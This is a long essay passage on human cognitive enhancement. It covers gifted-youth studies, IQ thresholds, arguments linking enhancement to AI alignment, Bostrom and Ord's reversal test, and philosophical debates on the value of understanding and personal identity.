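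Better degrees don't seem to be the only reason the ablest children did better. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 people from the top 1 per cent for more than 25 years. Among those with the same highest degree, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were still more likely to have published a scientific paper or obtained a patent.

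Qualities other than ability matter too. In the most able group, 19 per cent of those who had qualified in mathematics held a patent by their mid-thirties, compared with about 1 per cent of American adults. That comparison exaggerates the effect of ability, because nearly all of them were men and most had studied technical subjects. Among graduate students at leading American science and engineering departments, 27 per cent held a patent at a similar age. Those students had already shown that they wanted a technical career, which a test at 12 cannot measure.

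According to a reader of Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, the writer Erik Hoel objects that the results do not show what able children achieve without help, because 95 per cent of the participants in one of the follow-ups had skipped ahead at school in some way. But help that almost everyone received cannot easily explain the differences among participants, unless the highest scorers received more of it.

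Tests can also miss great talent. In the 1920s, Lewis Terman selected gifted children with a mainly verbal test and turned away Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who both went on to win the Nobel Prize in Physics. Lubinski and Benbow report that verbal and mathematical scores at age 13 accounted for 10.5 per cent of the variation in the kind of creative work people had produced by 48. Adding a test of spatial reasoning raised this to 18 per cent. The pattern of someone's abilities predicts their field better than their overall level does, though the level better predicts how much they will achieve. Enhancing one specific ability might therefore change what people choose to do as well as how well they do it.

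Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, looked for a threshold in the general population above which greater ability stops helping, using four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. People with higher ability in youth tended to do better in most areas of work, education, health and social life. Models that let the benefits level off or reverse at high ability improved the predictions by only about 0.1 percentage points on average. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs its own psychological studies, found much the same, except on a measure of being a good employee.

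A sample of that size should contain about 4,400 people with IQs above 120, but only about 66 above 145 and one or two above 160. It therefore provides strong evidence against a threshold at 120 but almost no evidence about one at 150. Stanley's study is much more useful for testing the higher threshold.

Earnings look like an exception, but luck could explain why. In 2023 Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol reported that among Swedish men, average ability rose with wages but levelled off among the highest earners. Big Think concluded that ability can take a person only so far, but that does not follow. Suppose luck occasionally multiplies someone's income by ten, whatever their ability. The highest earners will then be mostly lucky people, and their average ability will level off even if a cleverer person can always expect to earn more.

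Luck and character also explain why the link between intelligence and creative achievement is weak. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, give a correlation of about 0.2 after correction for measurement error. Intelligence therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences between people in creative achievement. Intelligence can still matter a great deal for rare achievements. If both traits follow a normal curve, someone with an IQ of 145 has about a 4 per cent chance of being in the top 1 per cent for creative achievement, compared with 0.9 per cent for an average person. For the top 1 in 10,000, the advantage grows to about tenfold.

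### Beyond the levels anyone has studied

There is little evidence about IQs above about 160. *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection* (Lubinski, 2025) describes a 1928 study in which Leta Hollingworth and Margaret Cobb followed two groups of children from age eight to eleven, one with IQs close to 145 and the other close to 165. The higher-IQ group learned more in reading, arithmetic and science, and the tests were too easy to show the full difference. In Stanley's study, too, some 12-year-olds scored at the top of the SAT.

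So the benefits of ability show no sign of running out among the most able people psychologists have tested, and it would be a coincidence if they stopped just beyond that point. But the size of the benefit at an IQ of 200 is a guess. Someone that able might find few colleagues who could follow their work, and might be limited by things other than thinking, such as money or the time experiments take. The evidence of benefit is much better for large increases within the familiar range, such as raising someone's IQ from 100 to 150.

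But these studies measure individual success, and some kinds of success are competitive. If every candidate became cleverer, leading universities would still have the same number of chairs. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord quote the bioethicist Søren Holm, who asked what would become of the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge "if all could go there". Patents and discoveries are different because other people can use them. In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), Lubinski, Benbow and Harrison Kell count 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents from two of Stanley's groups. Some of those would have appeared anyway under someone else's name, so the count overstates what the participants' ability added to the world.

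Grander claims have the same problem. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* repeats an estimate that about a hundred scientists saved more than 5.5 billion lives through advances such as chlorinated water, penicillin and the measles vaccine. This credits each scientist with every life saved since, which assumes nobody else would ever have made the discovery. Greater ability mostly brings discoveries sooner. If a treatment saves a million lives a year and a cleverer researcher finds it five years earlier, that researcher has saved five million lives.

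### Problems that may be too hard for present humans

Some problems may be too hard for even the best scientists, or too hard for them to solve in the years available. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Nature isn't a game that only gives humanity 'fair' challenges". Yudkowsky and Soares think that aligning a superintelligent machine with human interests is possible in principle, but that humans are nowhere near knowing how to do it.

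Yudkowsky and Soares worry in particular that researchers cannot tell a real solution from one that merely looks good. Alchemists believed they were learning to turn lead into gold, and kept believing it despite repeated failure. Most fields can recover from such mistakes, but a failed attempt to control a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his speed of thought, could notice when they were rationalising, and might eventually expect an idea to work only if it actually would.

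A calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose one proposed solution in a thousand works, and a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the accepted proposals will work. For 90 per cent of them to work, the reviewer would have to accept only about one bad proposal in 10,000, a thousandth of the original rate. Having more ideas of the same quality would not raise the share that works. Ashby's view that intelligence is fundamentally selection fits this case well, because the scarce ability is rejecting wrong answers.

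Nobody knows whether one or two steps beyond Einstein would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein found general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. But he spent his last three decades on a unified theory that never worked, and Isaac Newton wrote about a million words on alchemy. These cases are consistent with the claim that humans are not yet clever enough to recognize their own errors, but equally consistent with the view that this kind of error has little to do with intelligence.

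AI is now an obvious alternative to enhanced humans, and it is already the faster route for mathematical problems, where a computer can check each line of a proof. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can check in this way whether an AI system's plan for aligning a superintelligence is safe. If so, enhanced humans would be most useful for problems whose answers are hard to verify, provided other people had good reason to trust the enhanced humans.

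Benson-Tilsen reaches a similar conclusion in *HIA and X-risk part 1* by a more general argument. Only a narrow range of actions leads to a good outcome. Anyone with a knife can injure a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep and what to do next. It is easier to make nuclear fuel melt down than to draw steady power from it. Extra understanding should therefore help people who want to do something difficult and good more than it helps people who want to cause harm. The difference should be greatest for problems that allow only one attempt, since nobody can solve those by trial and error.

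He adds three social reasons. If millions of exceptionally able people were already curing diseases and making good films, there would be less reason to gamble on powerful AI to do it. If enhancement were open to everyone, it would also strengthen the majority who want dangerous research regulated. AI researchers who now dismiss warnings because they think they are cleverer than their critics would find that harder if the critics were obviously cleverer than them. This last effect helps only if the enhanced critics are right, because if they agreed on a mistake, their reputation would spread it just as effectively.

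### Why enhancement cannot win a race with AI

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that enhancement is not "a plan that can run alongside AI development". Their proposal depends on first stopping the development of more powerful AI. Even if medicine soon produced researchers well beyond Einstein, those researchers would probably need many years or decades to solve the problem, and they could not do it under the pressure of an arms race. Yudkowsky and Soares also ask people who dislike human enhancement to support a halt anyway and argue about enhancement afterwards.

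In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects possible reasons against his own project and considers what would happen if AI development were not halted. If building a superintelligence would take 20 years and learning to align it would take 40, enhanced people who doubled the speed of both would cut the times to 10 and 20 years. Alignment would still come second, and the danger would arrive a decade sooner.

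The speedup might also differ between AI development and alignment. AI developers can run many experiments at once and combine each new training method with many others. Alignment researchers often make progress by finding out why an approach cannot work, which they have to understand before looking elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment would gain most from a few extremely able people, while AI development would also gain from many fairly able ones. If he is right, the kind of enhancement matters, because embryo selection, which adds about seven IQ points, would mainly produce fairly able people, while strong amplification could produce extremely able ones.

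Some people dispute that enhancement will come too late. One commenter on the essay thought enhancement was clearly slower than AI, then softened this to "quite likely" after a reply that there was a substantial chance of having enough time. A later reply included a guess that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 or 10 years, although the children would still have to grow up.

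### Does better judgement come with intelligence?

Another commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* attacked the argument at its centre. About 11 million people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. The commenter's example was Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. Ten years ago, such people might simply not have thought about AI, but that excuse no longer works. The commenter concluded that "strategic competence", the ability to see which problems matter most and act on it, hardly depends on intelligence. In that case, enhancement would do little for humanity's judgement and might create harder strategic problems. (After a reader objected that the estimate applied the test norms of rich countries to the whole world, the commenter reduced it to about 7.5 million.)

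A low share is weak evidence on its own because it needs to be compared with the share among everyone else. Suppose a thousand people worked full-time on AI risk and half of them had IQs above 145. One in 22,000 people above that level would be doing the work, compared with one in 16 million below it. People above 145 would then be roughly 700 times as likely to work on the problem, though education and contacts would explain much of that difference. The argument also assumes that AI risk deserves this priority, and some of the 11 million people with IQs above 145 have surely considered the question and disagreed.

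Experiments on motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants, give the commenter better support. In 2013 Dan Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 Americans a small table of figures that was easy to misread. When the table described a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually interpreted it correctly. When the same figures described a ban on carrying handguns, skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics, so the most numerate people were the most divided. A replication by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021 again found political bias but did not confirm that it grew with numeracy. Keith Stanovich and colleagues reviewed related work in 2013 and concluded that the tendency to favour one's own side has very little to do with intelligence. This evidence suggests that intelligence does little to protect people from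 bias, whether or not it makes them more biased.

Forecasting gives a more hopeful result. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues analysed two years of predictions by 743 people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. People with higher intelligence scores tended to be more accurate. Open-mindedness, training and frequent revision also helped. Academic standing seems to be a worse guide to accuracy. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* describes a study in which experts predicted the results of an experiment. The experts wrongly expected full professors with many citations to predict better than PhD students.

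These findings may be consistent with each other. Forecasters in a tournament learn how wrong they were and have little reason to want a particular answer. Someone who has built a career on developing AI gets no such feedback about a catastrophe that has not happened, and has strong motives to believe it never will. Benson-Tilsen calls this danger Sinclair's Razor, after the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

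*HIA and X-risk part 1* replies that self-deception has limits and that understanding strengthens those limits. People rarely convince themselves that they can fly off a roof. Most would also recoil from a needle just used on someone with HIV, even though the virus is invisible, because they understand how infection works. A sufficiently clever AI researcher might feel the same about a dangerous experiment. This is plausible for dangers that follow from well-established science, but the theory of what a superintelligence would do is much less settled than the theory of infection, so a clever person could more easily argue the danger away.

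Benson-Tilsen also says that wisdom and judgement are difficult cognitive tasks, so more brainpower should improve them, but he takes seriously the possibility that it would not. A three-year-old suddenly given an adult's strength and self-control would do little harm, but one given only the strength would be a disaster. Companies could produce a similar imbalance if they select embryos by IQ because it is easy to measure. One commenter wished for a "WQ test" of wisdom but noted that none exists. Wisdom may be easier to teach than intelligence, which would make the upbringing of enhanced children at least as important as their genes.

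### The reversal test

With so much uncertainty on both sides, people tend to fall back on intuition, and so may favour whatever already exists. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a reliable supply and the other with an unreliable one. Offered six combinations of price and reliability, about 60 per cent of each group preferred the one they already had, and fewer than 6 per cent preferred the one the other group had.

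They propose the reversal test as a check for this bias. They would ask anyone who thinks that safely raising everyone's intelligence would have bad consequences overall whether safely lowering it would be good. Almost nobody thinks so. An objector who says no must believe that present intelligence is at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Very few points on a typical curve are like that, so the objector needs to explain why we are at one. If they can't, the objection probably comes from a preference for the status quo.

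Some objections pass the test, such as the objection to making everyone four inches taller, which would bring no obvious benefit when buildings, clothes and vehicles suit people of the present height. Bostrom and Ord consider similar reasons for keeping intelligence at its present level. Evolution might have produced the best level, but what it selected for differs from what we value, and conditions have changed. Raising intelligence would be disruptive, but schools already rewrite their curricula often. There are risks, but greater intelligence would also help people deal with pandemics and other threats.

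The double reversal test is meant to weigh all such costs at once. In the test, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems clear that people should take it. Years later, the poison begins to disappear. If nobody acts, everyone will gradually become more intelligent than people were before the disaster. Adding poison to the water to prevent this seems absurd. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it would also be good to raise it to the same level now, without any poison.

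The thought experiment is persuasive but not perfectly fair. Poisoning a reservoir is horrifying, and some of our reluctance may come from that rather than from a judgement about the effects of greater intelligence. Bostrom and Ord accept that the two cases may differ morally and confine their argument to consequences. They also admit that the simple reversal test is less decisive for very large changes. The optimal level of intelligence could easily fall within the next hundred IQ points, though it is unlikely to fall within five points of our current level.

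Some critics try to meet the challenge directly. Monro (2021), in *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, accepts that greater intelligence could benefit the person who has it but argues that rich people would probably get it first, which would be seriously unjust to those who could not afford it. Bostrom and Ord had asked whether the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage, or if nobody had learned to read until everyone could. These questions show that equality is not all that matters, but an unequal gain could still do harm.

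In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord missed a way to meet the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer cases than they think. He also questions their example of a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, deciding whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or science, but Clarke doubts that it would have become happier, because people in pre-industrial societies seem at least as happy as people in industrial ones. However, both kinds of society consist of modern humans with the same kind of brain, so that comparison is about technology rather than intelligence.

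A better explanation for why current intelligence might be a local optimum is that society has adapted to it. Benson-Tilsen makes this argument in *HIA and X-risk part 2* as a reply to the reversal test. Tax laws, for example, are written for people with a certain skill at finding loopholes. If a new generation were far more skilled than the older officials who wrote the laws, the laws could stop working. The same could happen to the rules that restrain dangerous research.

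How much this proves depends on how the cost of a poor fit grows. Suppose each extra IQ point brings one unit of benefit, and a sudden rise of *d* points costs *d*²/60 units because institutions no longer fit. The net benefit is

*d* − *d*²/60

A rise of 30 points gains 15 units, a rise of 60 gains nothing, and a rise of 90 loses 45. On these assumptions, a small rise is worthwhile even though institutions fit the present level perfectly. Four rises of 15 points, with time for institutions to adapt after each, would gain 45 units in total. But if even the first point caused a loss of two units through disruption, the present level would be a local optimum until institutions changed.

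Bostrom and Ord reply that the disruption from change happens once, while the benefits are permanent. That is true of rewriting a curriculum, but not of losing control of a dangerous technology, from which there might be no recovery. The fit between institutions and current intelligence is therefore a reason to raise intelligence slowly, but not to rule out raising it. Even four rounds of embryo selection, at about seven IQ points each, would take a century. Many of the people who most want enhancement fear they will not have that long because of AI, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares would halt AI first.

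## Is understanding worth having for its own sake?

A cure for a disease saves as many lives whether a machine or a brilliant human finds it. So if understanding is only a means to results, people lose nothing by leaving it to whatever produces the results most efficiently. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* claims that mind is also an end. Philosophers would say it has final value (worth for its own sake) as well as instrumental value (worth as a means to something else).

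Imagine two scientists who each spend forty years trying to work out why we dream. Both die happy and certain of their answers, and nobody ever finds a practical use for either theory. But only one of them was right. Hedonists, who believe only pleasure is good for its own sake, have to say the two lives went equally well. Anyone who would rather have been the scientist who was right seems to value understanding itself, not just the feeling of it.

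Intuitions like this are unreliable evidence. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and expected most of us to refuse to plug in for life. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard instead asked students to suppose that they were already in such a machine and could leave it for their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, nearly half chose to stay. Part of the reluctance to plug in is therefore a preference for the life one already has, the same bias that Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to detect. But slightly more than half chose to leave for a reality they knew nothing about, which suggests that contact with the truth matters to some degree.

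### Mill's competent judges

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill was a hedonist, but he thought that some kinds of pleasure were better than others. His *Utilitarianism* (1863) defines the better of two pleasures as the one that nearly everyone who has experienced both prefers, leaving aside any feeling of moral duty. If these judges disagree, the majority decides. If they would not give up one pleasure for any amount of the other, even though the one they prefer brings more discontent, that pleasure is superior in quality.

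Mill thought that people who know both bodily and mental pleasures clearly favour the mental ones. He argued that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool was more satisfied. In his view, it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and a fool who disagrees knows only one side of the question.

Socrates may not know both sides, though. He was once an ignorant child, but never a contented adult of low ability. Mill also has to explain why some people who once loved learning later settle for simpler pleasures. He replies that they have lost the capacity for higher ones, a capacity he compares to a tender plant. That must sometimes be true, but applying it as a general rule would make his claim impossible to refute, because anyone who chose the simpler life would no longer count as a judge.

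Bostrom extends Mill's argument to abilities beyond the human range in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. An extra $100 means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but highly able people seem at least as eager to improve their abilities as everyone else. A gifted musician usually practises harder than someone with no ear for music. To rule out fame and money as the reason, Bostrom imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints. He guesses that the ablest in each field would still work at least as hard to improve. If greater ability is rewarding in itself all the way to the top of the human range, it would be odd if further gains just beyond that range were not.

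Bostrom says this rests on anecdotes and personal observation. He also notes that cause and effect could run the other way, since someone may have become a fine violinist because she wanted it more than others did. Even if he is right, the argument is much stronger evidence that the next step would be worthwhile than that the hundredth would be.

Mill's test also cannot distinguish between the two dream scientists, because they enjoyed themselves equally. It supports valuing the pleasure of thinking, whether or not the thoughts are true.

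### Perfectionism

Perfectionists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it develops the capacities central to human nature, whether or not the person enjoys it. The idea goes back to Aristotle, and the philosopher Thomas Hurka gave it a detailed modern form in *Perfectionism* (1993). He counts three capacities as central, which are physical fitness, the ability to form true and well-grounded beliefs, and the ability to carry out one's aims. Because true belief counts on this view, the scientist who was right had the better life.

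Perfectionists have to say which knowledge matters, because someone could gain many true beliefs just by counting blades of grass. Hurka ranks beliefs by how much of the world they cover and how many other beliefs they help to explain. By this measure, the law of gravity, which explains tides, orbits and falling apples, is more worth knowing than the number of blades on one lawn, which explains almost nothing.

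One simple way to score understanding is to give each belief one point, plus one for every other belief it explains. Someone who knows 21 unconnected facts scores 21. Someone who knows one principle that explains four laws, each of which explains four facts, also has 21 beliefs but scores 57, because the laws earn 16 extra points and the principle earns 20 for explaining both the laws and the facts. A larger mind could score much higher, because much of what humans know is scattered among specialists. A physicist who understands relativity may know almost no immunology, and no single person sees whatever connections there are between the most distant fields.

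The weak point is the premise that fulfilling human nature is good. Bostrom thinks human nature contains too much that is bad for fulfilling it to be a reason in favour of anything. If biology determined our purpose, that purpose would be to pass on our genes, and a man could lead an excellent life by donating sperm as often as possible. No moral philosopher Bostrom knows of accepts this. But he adds that a perfectionist who chooses reason as the central capacity has no grounds for stopping at the human level, because a posthuman could develop reason further.

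One can accept Hurka's conclusion without the premise. In *The Best Things in Life* (2011), he simply lists knowledge as good in itself, alongside pleasure, achievement, virtue and love. This view is more plausible, but it leaves open how to weigh knowledge against the other goods when they conflict.

The most extreme views of this type leave out human interests. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) discusses Ted Chu, who thinks human happiness is worthwhile only if it serves the evolution of the universe. Chu wants humans to create nonbiological "cosmic beings" to continue that evolution after us. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt a goal that serves none of their values. Perfectionists face a milder form of this question whenever they praise knowledge that nobody wants or enjoys.

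### What we would value if we knew it

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, the American philosopher David Lewis (2009) proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He defined valuing something as wanting to want it, so an addict who hates his craving does not value the drug. In Bostrom's version, something is valuable for a person if they would value it when perfectly rational, perfectly well informed and perfectly acquainted with it.

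Under the theory, something can be valuable before anyone appreciates it. A child who cannot see the point of algebra might love it after learning some. Similarly, a form of understanding beyond the human range could already be valuable for people alive today because of their current dispositions.

But Bostrom uses Lewis's theory in the posthuman paper to show what his case lacks, not to prove it. Able people who want to be even more able are not perfectly rational, and they have never experienced what they are asking for. If they did, they might change their minds. So he treats their enthusiasm as evidence, which a critic could overturn by, for instance, finding a mistake in their reasoning.

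Nobody can be fully acquainted with posthuman understanding without having a posthuman mind, and the change that produced such a mind might also change what its owner wants. Suppose an operation gives a woman a superb gift for number theory but also makes her indifferent to everything else. She would know exactly what number theory is like and would approve of it wholeheartedly, but we would have little reason to trust her approval. Lewis's theory therefore requires us to separate what people learn about a thing from any change that merely makes them like it, which could be very difficult in a rebuilt brain.

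### Judges who do not exist yet

Mill and Lewis both appeal to judges, but nobody alive has the experience to judge a mind beyond human genius. Perfectionists need such judges less, because they do not define value by anyone's preferences. They still have to decide, however, whether a large gain in knowledge would make up for a loss of friendship or pleasure, without having experienced that gain.

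People are often poor judges of lives very different from their own. Bostrom cites research on paraplegia, which many able-bodied people think would make life not worth living, though most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. In another study, researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 whether they would accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health. About 41 per cent would not give up any time, and the patients as a group would give up much less than the people answering on their behalf had assumed.

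So we should give little weight to our failure to see the appeal of a posthuman life. But these studies also show how well people adapt. If most people come to accept a serious disability, an enhanced person's satisfaction would not be strong evidence that the enhancement was an improvement.

A reversible enhancement would be a better test. Someone could spend a year at each level and then choose, although her memory of the higher level might be poor. In *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation turns Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, into a genius for a few months. Afterwards he remembers having been clever, but he can no longer understand the scientific paper he wrote or tell what he has lost.

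### Agar's case for staying close to human limits

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar defends improvements to levels within or close to the present human range and rejects those that go far beyond it. His argument depends on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods. A chess player can win prize money, an external good that she could have earned in other ways. She can also enjoy planning an attack, an internal good available only to people who play chess. A machine could supply the external goods of many activities, but radical enhancement might deprive people of the internal ones.

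Agar argues that people care about a feat only if they can imagine, with some accuracy, performing it. *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), an essay by the philosopher John Danaher, explains this with Agar's example of Garry Kasparov. Club players can read Kasparov's notes and follow his plans because he once played at their level. Nobody can imagine being Deep Blue, the computer that examined 200 million positions a second when it beat him in 1997, and the public still prefers to watch humans. Agar accepts that enhanced people might find their new activities thrilling, but he argues that those activities have no such value for us as we are now, so we would do better to keep the ones that already excite us.

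Danaher replies that this explains why superhuman feats bore people but does not show that the feats lack value. He also doubts that they are all so hard to imagine. One of Agar's examples is a 262-mile race between people whose blood contains tiny oxygen-carrying machines. Danaher can imagine sprinting and can imagine running for a long time, so he sees no reason why he couldn't imagine both together.

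Danaher agreed with Agar about computer chess, but later events count against them both. After the program AlphaZero appeared in 2017, grandmasters eagerly studied its games and began to copy the way it pushed the pawns at the edge of the board. They could see the purpose of its moves even though they could not imagine its calculations. Understanding the reasons behind a feat may be enough for people to care about it.

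Enhanced people might still lose interest in the things they used to love. Bostrom had replied to this objection before Agar's books appeared, arguing that someone who learns to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song, and that people who find old challenges too easy can take on harder ones. Bronstein (2010), reviewing Agar's earlier *Humanity's End*, is unconvinced, noting that although we share some relationships with chimpanzees, few of us take great joy in picking lice off each other or eating ants with a stick.

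Both sides are probably right about different pleasures. Noughts and crosses becomes dull once a child discovers how to force a draw, because the fun lay in not knowing. A sunset stays beautiful after someone learns why it is red. Greater intelligence would spoil pleasures that depend on difficulty and leave most others intact. Mathematics offers both kinds. Solving a problem is enjoyable only while it is hard, but a beautiful proof can still please someone who has known it for decades.

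Agar also argues that values are relative to a species, so humans should judge enhancement by human standards. Blackford answers that human standards need not include a wish to stay human. Many people resent the limits on their memory or lifespan, and that resentment is also human.

The American bioethicist Leon Kass goes further, writing that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising and that trying to turn him into "more than a man might be so as well". He warns of a future like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, with its shallow, drugged population. Bostrom replies in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that Huxley's characters are not posthuman. Their rulers have deliberately stunted their minds, so the novel is a warning against diminishing people.

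Bostrom's defence depends on there being a whole society suited to posthumans. When asked whether a lone posthuman would be miserable without equals, he answers that there need not be only one. But the first enhanced people would have to live without such a society, perhaps for decades.

### Would it still be the same person?

Even if a posthuman life would be better than a human one, a human may not be able to have it. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, who believes that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. It does not follow that Bloggs should want to become Haydn, because he would have to lose his whole personality and all his memories, goals and skills, and no Bloggs would be left to benefit.

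Bostrom thinks that people could survive enhancement as the same people. The case for this is strongest if they gain new abilities without losing old ones, change gradually, choose each step freely and can still use their old abilities. It also helps if they keep their memories and many of their basic desires and relationships, and if the change makes sense as part of their life story. He does not think that all of these conditions are necessary.

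His main argument is a comparison with growing up, which he also uses in the *Letter from Utopia*. Adults have far greater abilities than they had as babies, though they have lost some, such as the ability to learn a language without an accent. If the adult is the same person as the baby, a posthuman could be the same person as the human who became one. If the adult is not the same person, losing one's identity in this strict sense is not a misfortune, since nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up.

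The comparison is good but incomplete, because a baby has no career, marriage or convictions to lose. In Bostrom's own picture of enhancement, even in the early stages, still within the human range, the enhanced person stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends and finds new ones who talk about more important things. People do this without enhancement too. But his conditions for survival include keeping many old relationships, and a much larger gain would strain those relationships far more.

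The bioethicist Walter Glannon has argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable, because the person at the end would share too few memories and plans with the person at the beginning. Suppose people keep 98 per cent of their memories, aims and traits from each year to the next. They would have about half of the originals after 35 years, and less than 2 per cent after 200. The British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished direct connections like these from continuity, an overlapping chain in which each stage is strongly connected to the next. The 200-year-old is continuous with the young person but has almost no direct connection to them.

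So the speed of change matters. If the same 98 per cent disappeared in one night, there would be neither direct connection nor continuity, and it would be natural to say that a successor had replaced the original person. Enhancement could also slow the loss. If people kept 99.5 per cent each year, 37 per cent would remain after 200 years. Bostrom replies to Glannon that a better memory would preserve more of the past, and that people can have projects that last for centuries.

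Slow change would also help with the missing judges. Someone who has taken one step can compare her life with what it was a year earlier, advise people who haven't taken that step yet, and decide whether to go on. For much the same reason, Blackford recommends approaching radical enhancement through a series of moderate enhancements. He notes that a medical student can ask doctors how the job will affect her, but the first radically enhanced person would have nobody to ask.

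Small steps do not entirely remove the difficulty. The philosopher L. A. Paul asks whose preferences should count when a choice will change them, those of the person before the choice or after it. At each small step, the two sets of preferences will nearly agree. But a long series of steps, each acceptable to the person taking it, could still end somewhere the original person would have hated, which is one form of value drift.

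Some people may have commitments that they could not keep if they became posthuman. Bostrom gives the example of Mr Bloggs, who is devoted to his wife and never wants to go against her deepest wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman might then be bad for him, but thinks such cases are unusual. Most people could finish their projects and keep their promises better with greater abilities.

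Other critics say that a good life makes sense only within a particular way of life. They argue that turning into a posthuman might not be good for a human, just as turning into a rhododendron would not be good for a clover. Bostrom replies that plants have interests only metaphorically, while people care what happens to them. Needing sleep gives a person a reason to sleep, but not a reason to refuse a change that would remove the need.

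How much of this matters depends on the method. Embryo selection changes nobody, because the enhanced child is a new person from the start. A destructive brain scan raises the problem most acutely. If technicians ran two emulations from one scan, both would remember being the original person, but could not both be that person. Chalmers regards gradual replacement of the brain, with the person conscious throughout, as the safest way to survive the move to a computer. The letter's promise that the reader could become its writer fits this kind of slow change in an adult, but not the genetic methods that are closest to working.

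### Insight as a guide to what is worth having

The value of understanding as a means and its value as an end can support each other. The *Letter from Utopia* urges people to redesign their emotions to feel much greater joy, but Bostrom has its writer warn that "fools will build fools' paradises" and advise waiting until they have the wisdom to do it properly. Someone who made herself perfectly content before gaining that wisdom might never want to find out whether she had missed anything better. Greater insight would reduce that risk and also produce the judges that Mill's test requires.

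More time and ability would not guarantee more insight. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom wonders what Beethoven or Goethe might have become if they had lived in good health until today. They might have developed a maturity that nobody has yet reached, or become "rigid old grumps" who talked only about the achievements of their youth.

### Results without understanding

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the American mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians' job is to help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, not merely to produce theorems. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed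 came from people wanting a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

Thurston had seen what happens when mathematicians are given results without understanding. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. He concluded that he had given them answers in his papers without teaching them how he thought, so there seemed to be little left for them to do. When he later worked on the shapes of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas, and the field grew.

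The AI proofs of 2026 separated results from understanding on a much larger scale. Dana Moshkovitz had a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture but could not see why it worked. The proof was enough to know that the conjecture is true, but the work of understanding why had hardly begun. By contrast, Khanna, Putterman and Song turned an AI system's ideas about minimum spanning trees into an argument that people can follow. By Thurston's standard, this was mathematical progress, even though most of the ideas were not theirs.

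Thurston may have underrated results that come without understanding. An engineer can use an algorithm without knowing why it works, and if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician could build on it without following the proof. But as machines get better at supplying these purely practical benefits, the practical reason for enhancing human minds weakens, at least in fields where a computer can check the answers. The value of understanding for its own sake remains as strong a reason as before, because no machine can understand something on a person's behalf.

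Someone could reply that the machine itself understands the proof, so the world contains as much understanding as before. A perfectionist might accept this if the machine really has beliefs and sees how they explain one another. Mill could accept it only if the machine also enjoys what it is doing, and according to Bostrom's letter, the value of mind lies in awareness. Nobody knows whether current AI systems are aware of anything.

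Better explanations might also produce understanding more easily than better brains would. If a clear account of the Unique Games proof would let any trained mathematician understand it, nobody needs an enhanced mind for that. Enhancement would be necessary only for truths that unenhanced people cannot understand even with the best possible explanation.

### Life when effort is unnecessary

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do if machines could do every useful task better than humans. Paid work would disappear first. Many leisure activities would also lose their practical purpose, because people exercise partly to be healthy and study partly to gain knowledge, and sufficiently advanced technology could provide both health and knowledge directly.

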